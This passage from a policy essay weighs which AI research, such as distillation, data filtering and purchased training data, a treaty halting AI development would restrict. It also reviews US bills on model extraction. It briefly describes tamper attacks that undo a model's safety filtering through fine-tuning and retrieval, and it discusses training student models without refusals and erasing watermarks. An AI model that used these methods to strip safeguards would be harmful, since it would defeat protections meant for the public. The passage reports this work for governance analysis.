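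Keeping the mathematics dataset secret matters to a regulator trying to limit the spread of capabilities, but hardly at all to one trying to keep the frontier from advancing. If a single company keeps the data to itself, few other people gain anything, but the company may still train a model that is better at mathematics than any existing one. Whether it could depends on how far a model trained on verified answers can surpass the model that wrote them.

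The clearest conflict is over the laptop model. Anyone with a few suitable chips can already run its teacher, so the laptop model adds no new capability, but it lets many more people use the existing one, on machines that inspectors won't see. The new loss spreads capability further because other developers can apply it to every open teacher, including later ones. A frontier regulator might still want to examine the loss. In a note to an essay on software progress, Ho gives some chance that OpenAI's o3, a leading model in its day, came partly from distilling GPT-4.5. If so, a better loss could also be useful at the frontier.

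### Cheaper models also make room for stronger ones

A compute multiplier has two effects at once, so neither regulator can permit one and forbid the other. It brings an existing capability within reach of more people, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and it gives a developer at the cap a stronger model, which they call the performance effect. Tucker and colleagues (2020) described this difficulty for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues extended it to compute.

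How soon this matters for a frontier rule depends on the gap between the cap and the best existing model. If that model took 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, a capped developer needs a multiplier of more than 100 to pass it. Twenty-six independent improvements of 1.2x each would be enough. Only the last would break a rule against raising the frontier, and by then the other twenty-five would be widely known. So a regulator who cares only about the frontier has a reason to restrict the web filter long before it raises the frontier. This is presumably why the November draft restricts both work that raises capability and work that dramatically cuts the compute needed, even though Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent superintelligence.

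In some cases, an advance spreads capabilities while barely raising the frontier. On a task with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, more efficient training brings in more users but barely improves the best performance. The other case is distillation. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not by itself give a developer with 10^25 FLOP better ones.

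Even then, the saving leaves the developer compute for further training. If a teacher took 10^24 FLOP to train and its student gets close to it with 3 per cent of that, as DistilBERT did, the student takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If any further training counts as post-training under the November draft, the developer may still use up to 10^23 FLOP, more than three times what the student took, to try to get past the teacher.

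Counting a teacher's training compute as part of a distilled model's own would remove most of this room. Anthony Aguirre proposes this count in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which leaves space for students of many existing models. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, any student of DeepSeek-V3 would be over the limit before its own training began, because training DeepSeek-V3 took three times that much. A regulator who adopted this count to keep the frontier from rising would also restrict diffusion, since the rule would block every student of a teacher above the cap, including students far weaker than models already in public use.

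## The case for leaving data collection and scientific datasets unrestricted

The frontier rule and the diffusion rule both judge a project by its effect on models. Another position judges it by the kind of work involved. It leaves collecting, cleaning and labelling data unrestricted, and counts research as capability-advancing only if it improves a method for training general-purpose AI systems. A new dataset would not count, even if somebody later trained a language model on it.

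### Data work outside AI companies

Most data work has nothing to do with general-purpose models. Statisticians cleaned survey returns, linguists transcribed recordings and biologists annotated genomes long before language models existed, and they still do. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a medical project by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Snorkel AI, a supplier of training data. They worked on a model that finds patients with HER2-positive cancer, a type that responds to particular drugs. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The model identified HER2 status correctly 93 per cent of the time, and doctors now use it to find candidates for clinical trials. Snorkel also sells datasets to technology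 companies, so a ban on its methods would affect both cancer researchers and AI developers.

Some developers are legally required to curate their data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including some medical ones, to use training data that is relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. A treaty that banned data curation outright would forbid the work these developers must do to comply.

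Governments pay for datasets too. In 2026, China's National Data Administration issued a plan to improve the country's data resources for AI. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) points out that the White House's AI Action Plan calls high-quality training data a national strategic asset. Governments with such plans would probably resist a treaty that outlawed the plans.

Another argument is that a dataset has no effect on what AI can do until somebody trains a model on it, and a compute cap already controls training. Under the November draft, inspectors could examine the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP before the run began. Policing collection as well would help only against smaller runs and against developers who stockpiled data to use after the agreement ended. It would also greatly extend supervision. Article IX of the draft lets inspectors monitor the employment of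 researchers in areas adjacent to restricted research, and it lets the United States and China place auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. If data work counted as adjacent, a large medical data project could end up with auditors.

### Filtering as a safety measure

Developers can use data filtering to make a model less dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject if developers remove that subject from the training text. They chose biology relevant to weapons and measured the model's knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts.

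The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 biology documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This flagged 8.42 per cent of the main training text. The strict filter removed all flagged documents. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent as much compute as training.

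O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. On a harder form of the test, in which the model never sees the answer options side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

They also tested the models against tampering. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps usually undo the safeguards that developers add after pre-training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This attack took 17 hours on two chips and, by the usual rule of thumb, used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly an eight-hundredth of the Monitored Threshold, so no proposed compute cap would have stopped it.

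The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up the information that filtering had removed from its training data. None of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it such passages.

Newer work suggests that filtering gets more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, the filter slowed learning on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, and the slowdown was confined to that subject.

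A broad research ban could block this kind of safety work. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the Monitored Threshold. Under the November draft, the models would have needed advance approval and the filter would have had to be whitelisted.

But exempting all filtering would go too far, because a classifier that recognises virology papers can work in much the same way as one that recognises good textbooks, and selecting good textbooks saves training compute. A narrower exemption could cover filters that lower a model's scores in a named subject without raising them in any other. A developer could show that a filter qualifies by training small models with and without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

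### Six kinds of data under the exemption

How well Article VIII's exemption for specific applications works depends a good deal on the data.

If a national archive digitised ten million pages at 500 tokens a page, it would produce 5 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the 5.5 trillion in the 10^24 FLOP run described earlier. A model trained on them would know more history but presumably reason no better. Scanning documents is hardly research into training methods, so the archive probably wouldn't need the exemption. An AI company that scanned whole libraries would be a harder case, because good public text is becoming scarce. 姚 cites an Epoch AI estimate that developers will come close to exhausting it between 2026 and 2032.

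Climate data is easy to classify because the article names climate modelling among the work it encourages, and a language model gains almost nothing from temperature records. A protein dataset adds similarly little to general reasoning, and the article also encourages drug discovery. But the exemption depends only on whether data improves general capability, so it would also allow data on dangerous viruses.

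A corpus for a language with little text online mostly lets its speakers use abilities that models already have in English. It doesn't bring superintelligence closer, so it should be allowed, although a language isn't obviously an "application". A regulator who followed the diffusion rule strictly might object, since the corpus brings existing capabilities to more people. That seems a better reason to doubt the rule than to restrict the corpus.

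Expert-written reasoning problems are much harder to classify. Physicians' answers to difficult diagnostic questions fall under medical diagnosis, which the article exempts, but training a general model on them may teach it careful reasoning as well as medicine. How far such gains spread is uncertain. One founder told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other abilities. The article also exempts "scientific discovery", a phrase so broad that a seller could claim it covers almost any set of expert problems.

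Environments for software agents have the weakest claim to the exemption. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the attempts. Training then reinforces what worked. Filing an expense report is clearly a specific application, but the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Barber and Denain quote, observed that models trained on many checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning. Some environments also consist of AI research tasks. The exemption would presumably cover a single environment for an accounting firm's software, but not a varied collection that a frontier developer bought.

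Sellers could also call an environment a test, because developers use the same environments to train and to test models. Developers mostly use them for training, however. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for testing by 10 or 20 to one.

### Data that AI companies buy

This trade is the main objection to exempting all data work. AI companies pay for expert data and environments because these improve general models. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor, a large supplier, describes its business as having experts build environments that developers use to improve model capabilities. For one set of Mercor's tests, according to Dagher, 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, each spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and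 working software.

Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack may cost $300,000. Developers pay four to five times as much if the supplier agrees not to sell the same environment to anyone else, so they evidently expect exclusivity to give them an advantage.

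In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 billion a year would be about a fortieth of that annual rate. The costs are closer for a single task. Mechanize, which builds such environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on one task, not much more than the price of the more expensive tasks.

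Spending on data is an imperfect guide to how much the data improves a model. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes orders that passed through several subcontractors and came back with the first 5 per cent of the data good and the rest padding. Chinese developers now train models with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. Those comparisons would also be useful to the Research Controls division, since they measure how much a dataset improves a general model. A company that has paid for data after such a test can't easily argue that the data has no effect on capability.

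### Sales to Chinese developers

American politicians have examined the same trade for a different reason. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), published by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 20 November 2026, announced a joint report by two Republicans, John Moolenaar, who chairs that committee, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. They found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. They also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which makes it hard to tell how much the purchased data contributed.

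The amount of money involved is uncertain. Forbes reported in August that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traced that figure to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the figure covers data services in general, with no separate estimate for environments. 虎嗅网 estimates the core budget for advanced data in China at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. The Forbes and 虎嗅网 figures may cover different kinds of data, but the Forbes figure looks more like an upper estimate than a measurement.

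Individual deals are better evidence that the trade exists. Mercor gets about 2 per cent of its quarterly revenue from Chinese developers, according to Roko's Basilisk, and its competitor AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Tencent's list of data it wanted to buy included finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Scher and colleagues want to prevent self-improving AI, and a rule that exempted all data work would allow companies to sell data for it.

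Dagher quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on the effect of these purchases. It wrote that access to environments from Surge AI "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is an analyst's judgement, and a controlled comparison would require training the same models without the environments.

### Rules based on purpose, buyer or scale

A rule based on purpose fits the common intuition that cancer records differ from agent training data, and Article VIII partly relies on such a rule. The rule's weakness is that a dataset's purpose can change after the data exists. The same physicians' answers could go to a hospital this year and to a frontier developer the next.

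A dataset's size is easy to measure but is a poor guide to its effect on a language model. A climate archive can be enormous and do nothing for a language model, while ten thousand well-made tasks may help one a good deal. A threshold on spending would work somewhat better, since expert data is expensive for its size, but digitising a national archive is expensive too.

The US Justice Department already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, and Dagher proposes extending that programme to training data. Suppliers could not sell to listed Chinese AI developers. Before any other sale, they would have to establish who owned the customer and what model the data would train. The rule would cover only data that a supplier builds to a customer's specification, and it would exempt datasets open to the general public, partly to avoid conflict with constitutional protection of speech.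 Archives, language corpora and published scientific data would therefore remain unrestricted.

Such a rule is probably easier to enforce than one based on purpose, because suppliers serve a few well-known customers. Dagher cites one count in which four American companies hold more than 75 per cent of the market. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), a New York Post article, reports a milder suggestion from Representative Michael McCaul that companies wanting US government contracts should stop working for Chinese developers with military ties.

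Neither proposal would halt AI development, because both leave American developers free to buy. A list of forbidden Chinese customers would also make little sense in an agreement that China helped to lead. A halt would require barring everyone who develops general-purpose models in any country.

A restriction would also need to cover suppliers outside the United States. Palazzolo reported that the Australian company Appen increasingly serves Chinese developers. According to Dagher, a researcher who visited leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 found "almost no data industry" there, but that may be changing quickly. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reported that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was negotiating an investment at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

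Developers can avoid suppliers by hiring the experts themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had moved substantially more of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret. A rule about sales would not cover this work. To cover it, governments would have to restrict what a developer's own staff may build, which would make the rule depend on purpose again.

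### Controls on pathogen data

A fourth kind of rule, proposed for biology, depends on the subject of the data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) write that governments should be wary of limiting access to data, and they would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. They propose controls on a narrow class of newly created data about viruses, which they sort into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from it.

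| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, persist in the environment or escape detection |
| 3 | How readily viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment |
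| 4 | Which altered forms of potential pandemic viruses are more dangerous than the natural ones |

The restrictions would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which are secure systems where approved scientists run their own code. Only checked results would leave the system, and scientists could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patient records, though not for large AI training runs. Restrictions on data about a pathogen would lapse during a major outbreak, when rapid sharing saves lives.

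There is some evidence that viral data affects what biological models can do. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting sequences it had not seen and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity. Leaving data out of training therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data itself.

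Other biosecurity researchers reach similar conclusions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that biological models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. It recommends checking where training data comes from and excluding restricted pathogen sequences. For language models, *BioTIER* (2026) recommends removing the most dangerous biological content before training, limiting a middle category to verified scientists and leaving the rest unrestricted.

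These proposals would fill the gap that Article VIII leaves for dangerous viruses, with little effect on other sciences. But they depend on a close link between the subject of the data and what a model learns to do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the scheme's higher levels cover, and they would have to revise the scheme if models generalised that well. The link is weaker still for general reasoning, which a model can learn from data on law, programming or medicine. No list of subjects would separate the expert data that frontier developers buy from the data that hospitals and universities need, so a rule based on the buyer looks more workable for expert data.

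## Restricting acts of distillation while leaving research on the method free

Regulators can judge a purchase of expert data by who is buying. Several American lawmakers and policy analysts would similarly judge distillation by whether the teacher model's owner agreed to it. They want to penalise developers who train on a model's outputs without permission, but not restrict the technique itself. On this view, no research on distillation counts as capability-advancing. A researcher could invent, publish and teach a better distillation loss, and the law would apply only if somebody used it on a model they had no right to copy.

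### Why leave the technique alone?

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States should be ready to sanction Chinese laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. Fedasiuk writes that every AI laboratory distils models and that American companies distil their own. The method has also been public since at least 2015, the date of the paper Fedasiuk cites for it. Forbidding this standard compression technique now would mostly burden people who have copied nothing from anyone else.

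Fedasiuk adds that nobody could enforce a ban, because anyone who can read a model's answers, including an honest customer, can turn them into training data. Even if American companies could build models that nobody can distil, selling only those models would protect two or three large developers and harm everyone else.

The enforcement problem also counts against part of the act-based position. If nobody can tell what a customer does with a model's answers, a rule against unauthorised training is not much easier to enforce than a rule against distillation. Fraud is easier to detect because fake identities and resold accounts leave traces on the model owner's systems. "The act" can mean obtaining outputs by deception or training on them against the owner's wishes, and the second meaning covers many more people. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*,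 prefers something close to the first, and would prohibit intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities.

### House bill 8283

The bill that Maldonado wants to fix uses the broader meaning. H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, targets foreign developers who extract capabilities from closed American models. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby, a website that tracks bills. The full House had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

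As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it violates terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

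A foreign customer who paid under a real name but broke a no-training clause would therefore meet the definition. Investigators could infer the customer's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, a focus on particular capabilities, or timing that matched another model's development.

A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights private, sets the terms of use and offers access only through an interface the owner controls. The bill applies only if the owner is American and the attacker is foreign. It names China and Russia as countries of concern and lets the Secretary of State designate others, but it also covers any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack. Read literally, it could put a graduate student in Canada who attempts one on the same list as a large Chinese laboratory.

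The bill does not make distillation a crime. The State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and would publish their names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. If a company carried out an attack after that assessment, a government committee would vote on whether to add it to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on that list. The president could also freeze attackers' American property, but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion, arguing that the government can bargain by offering to withhold sanctions from a laboratory that stops its attacks.

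No provision of the bill restricts research on how to distil. The bill's definition excludes training that follows the owner's terms or that the owner has expressly authorised, and the opening section calls such training "a legitimate research method". The definition also excludes American companies that train on a rival's outputs, though the rival might sue them for breach of contract.

### Memoranda, voluntary standards and the November report

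The day after the committee's vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on foreign distillation, known as NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, lists four commitments: to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum does not prohibit anything, and the White House called lawful distillation part of a competitive ecosystem, according to Barchart's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of American AI Models*.

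The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, has a similar name but much less to do with distillation. It is mainly about getting military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It mentions distillation once, in a passage giving officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". It doesn't define such an attack or set a penalty.

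In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Johnson (2026) described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. H.R. 8283 had offered a definition six months earlier, but Harrigan and Whitesides still treated the question as open. Because the standards would be voluntary, this bill would not prohibit anything either.

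Whitesides also sponsors an antitrust bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let American developers exchange information about distillation attacks without fear of breaking competition law. According to his office's *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, companies could also agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. For anyone who wants to slow AI down, that power is probably more useful than the provisions on distillation, though it does not extend to training.

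The House chairmen's report of 20 November goes further, and one group of its recommendations is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" in the version published by the House Homeland Security Committee. But the recommendations that Smalley (2026) picked out in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* mostly concern where a model comes from. They include an American programme to build open models, a standard inventory of the AI components in a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bar would apply whether or not a model's developer had distilled anything. None of the recommendations would take effect unless Congress passed legislation or agencies used their existing powers.

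Fedasiuk reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. But by mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

### Terms of use and technical defences

For now, the owners of closed models do most of the enforcement. Their terms of use commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. The owners also restrict access by country, close accounts that look fraudulent, and limit how much of a model's reasoning customers can extract. Zhou reports that Anthropic tightened such safeguards in October. Hansen concedes that these measures may never stop distillation entirely, because people can open new accounts when a company closes their old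 ones.

Companies also have trouble enforcing their terms in court. An article on 虎嗅网 in July explained that a model's outputs are usually not trade secrets, and that American prosecutors can rarely reach people abroad even when they can identify them. These obstacles have led to demands for sanctions, which don't require the attacker to appear before an American judge.

Maldonado's first objection to H.R. 8283 is that it would give terms of use the force of public law. These terms are private contracts that differ between providers, change often, and may prohibit things that pose little risk. Under the third condition in the bill's definition, a company could make a foreign customer's lawful use of its model count as an extraction attack by changing its terms. This seems a serious flaw if the aim is national security, because the company decides what the government may punish. It is less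 of a flaw if the aim is to protect property, since owners normally decide who may use what they own.

### Objections from China and from users of open models

Chinese commentators dispute both the accusation and the remedy. The 虎嗅网 article accepts that fraudulent extraction is a real problem but argues that distillation is a routine technique and not inherently theft. It warns that broad rules on "distillation" or on collecting outputs could restrict normal research, and could make models more expensive for American developers to build and run while foreign developers continued distilling. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that supports action against extraction, gives nearly the same warning. It is also concerned about academic benchmarking. A researcher testing a model may send it thousands of similar queries, and under H.R. 8283 that pattern can count as evidence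 of a forbidden purpose.

ASIS International quotes Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Centre of International Security and Strategy, as writing that American beliefs about China's AI industry are shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not". This is a fair comment on the public evidence. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions, but it acknowledges that the debate has rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted, and that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese laboratory. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence each time it names an attacker.

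A critic may also object that restrictions on distillation are inconsistent. Media organisations and artists are suing American developers for training on their work without permission, as Johnson notes, and the critic may ask why a developer needs permission to train on a chatbot's answer if it needs none to train on a newspaper article. This objection is easier to answer when the rule prohibits fraud, because the offence is the deception, than when it rests only on terms of use.

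Advocates of open models are more concerned with how sanctions would affect American users. Fedasiuk quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that compete better on price, and cites the investor Bill Gurley, who argued that licensing and containing open models runs against free-market principles. Neither was defending fraudulent accounts. But if the government froze a Chinese developer's assets, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* predicts that American firms with products built on that developer's open models would face hard questions, and that cloud providers would face new screening duties. These burdens would fall on people who took no part in the extraction, though careful licences and transition periods could reduce them.

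### Whose permission would matter in a halt?

Hansen argues that if the American measures stopped foreign developers from copying American models cheaply, American companies would have a larger lead and could use it to slow down and test their models more thoroughly. Harrigan told Johnson that countries such as China prefer to stay six to twelve months behind, at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, and may overtake once the American market falters. If Harrigan is right, stopping the copying would make a unilateral slowdown less risky. Fedasiuk expects an end to the copying to slow Chinese progress but not halt it, because Chinese laboratories also do serious research of their own. H.R. 8283 would not require American companies to use their lead for safety.

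Act-based rules of this kind have a more basic problem in a global halt. FDD Action (2026), which supports H.R. 8283, argues that Chinese developers distil American models to get around chip export controls. A developer under a compute cap would have the same reason to distil models from before the halt, and for the cap's purposes it doesn't matter who owns those models.

Under an act-based rule, a company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the halt could go on training students from it indefinitely and could license other companies to do the same. All of those students would be lawful because the owner had agreed, but the owner's permission doesn't guarantee that a student is safe. Maldonado points out that the US Defense Department wants models free of usage restrictions, and that commercial models refuse up to 98 per cent of operationally relevant military queries. Agencies therefore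 have a motive to train students that don't refuse, and Maldonado thinks Congress should state explicitly that the government may distill models it has lawfully bought or licensed.

H.R. 8283 protects only closed models, so it would also not cover student models trained on openly released ones, even though an open model may itself have been built partly through extraction. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis in which a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from American models and others then gain those capabilities from published techniques and open releases. Sanctions on the first group would not easily reach the second, whose members have not deceived anyone.

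A halt could restrict acts of distillation and leave the method free, but with the agreement's technical body giving permission instead of the model's owner. Any training on the outputs of a model above some compute limit would need the body's approval, whether the model's weights were public or private. Researchers could still study distillation freely with teacher models below that limit. Aguirre's proposal to count the teacher's compute towards the student's total would have a similar effect, but it would ban many student models outright, whereas this rule would let officials judge each case.

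The approval that the November 2025 draft agreement requires for larger training runs would not be enough, because a lot of distillation needs little compute. The 虎嗅网 article describes fraudulent accounts that had about 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of training text, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training an existing model with 30 billion parameters on all of it would take

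6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and well below the Post-training Threshold of 10^23. A rule on distillation would have to depend on the size of the teacher as well as the size of the student's training run.

### What a ban on methods research would add

A ban on research into distillation methods would not, on its own, prevent any of the examples above, because a company could still distil its own model, or somebody else's, with techniques already in textbooks and free software. The ban could prevent only the discovery of new techniques, such as loss functions that make student models match their teachers more closely or ways for students to learn as much from fewer answers.

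The value of banning research on distillation depends on how much the method can still improve. If the remaining gains are small, a ban would achieve little. If a new method could produce a strong student model with a hundredth of the present compute, Barnett's point about irreversibility applies, and governments could stop it only before publication. Supporters of a ban can fairly say that the age of the basic method is weak evidence of how much improvement remains. The transformer was five years old when ChatGPT came out, and researchers have improved on it many times since.

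Distillation makes models cheaper to run. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. Electricity use also falls a good deal, though the exact saving depends on the hardware. These savings would matter more during a halt. Companies could not replace their large models with better ones, so making the existing ones cheaper to run would be among the most useful work left for their engineers. The book version of MIRI's Article VIII would restrict research into how to do this. A regulator who mainly fears diffusion, however, would see the cheaper models themselves as the harm.

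A ban could also hinder defences against distillation. Both Maldonado and the 虎嗅网 article call for more work on tracing and detecting extraction, and the article mentions watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's outputs. To find out whether a watermark survives distillation, researchers have to train student models on marked text and examine them, preferably using the best distillation methods available. An exemption for defensive research would help, but a paper on which methods erase a watermark is also useful to anyone who wants to erase one.

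The November draft's two categories of restricted research allow a milder approach. The Research Controls division could class work on distillation as controlled and ban only methods designed to make a student model outperform its teacher. Companies could then keep improving compression, and inspectors would learn of an unusually effective technique early. However, the government would be supervising a field that Fedasiuk and Maldonado want to leave alone, including university groups whose largest teacher model is already free to download.

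## How data filtering and mixture design work, and what they gain

As with distillation, the value of banning research on data filtering and mixture design depends on how much these methods can still improve. Both clearly count as capability-advancing under the broad definition, but it is harder to tell how large their gains are and how much of those gains developers have already achieved.

### From web page to training text

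Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web snapshots dating back to 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) turned 96 of these snapshots into training text and tested each processing step by training small models that differed only in their data. Later datasets mostly follow the same order of steps.

The first step is to extract the text of a web page from its code, leaving out menus and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it keeps too many of the menus. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared this version with the output of two other extraction tools by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each. The paper's main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. The model trained on Common Crawl's version scored 20.7, and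 the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5. This gain of 3.4 to 3.8 points is larger than the 2.7 points that the paper's best quality classifier added at the same model size.

Penedo and colleagues then removed pages from blocklisted adult sites, pages that were probably not in English, and very repetitive pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

The next step is deduplication, since the web is full of copies. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in any group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that the pages have in common, the chance of this is

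1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Pages that share half their sequences match about 5 per cent of the time, pages that share three quarters match 77 per cent of the time, and pages that share nine tenths almost always match.

Removing more duplicates doesn't always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed them across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained and the models barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that survived was worse than the 90% they had deleted, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Good pages probably stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the procedure deleted the earlier copies. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked better.

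Rule-based cleaning removes pages that look wrong by simple measures. Penedo and colleagues compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse set of pages, tested 16 candidate rules, and kept three. They dropped a page if:

- at most 12 per cent of its lines ended in punctuation;
- at least 10 per cent of its characters were in duplicated lines; or
- at least 67 per cent of its lines were shorter than 30 characters.

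These rules removed about 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 per cent. Together with some older rules, they produced FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. A quality classifier then cut this to 1.3 trillion tokens to make FineWeb-Edu.

### How the labels define quality

A quality classifier needs examples of good and bad text, and one of the two main ways to get them is to have a language model rate pages. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small model to predict the ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3.

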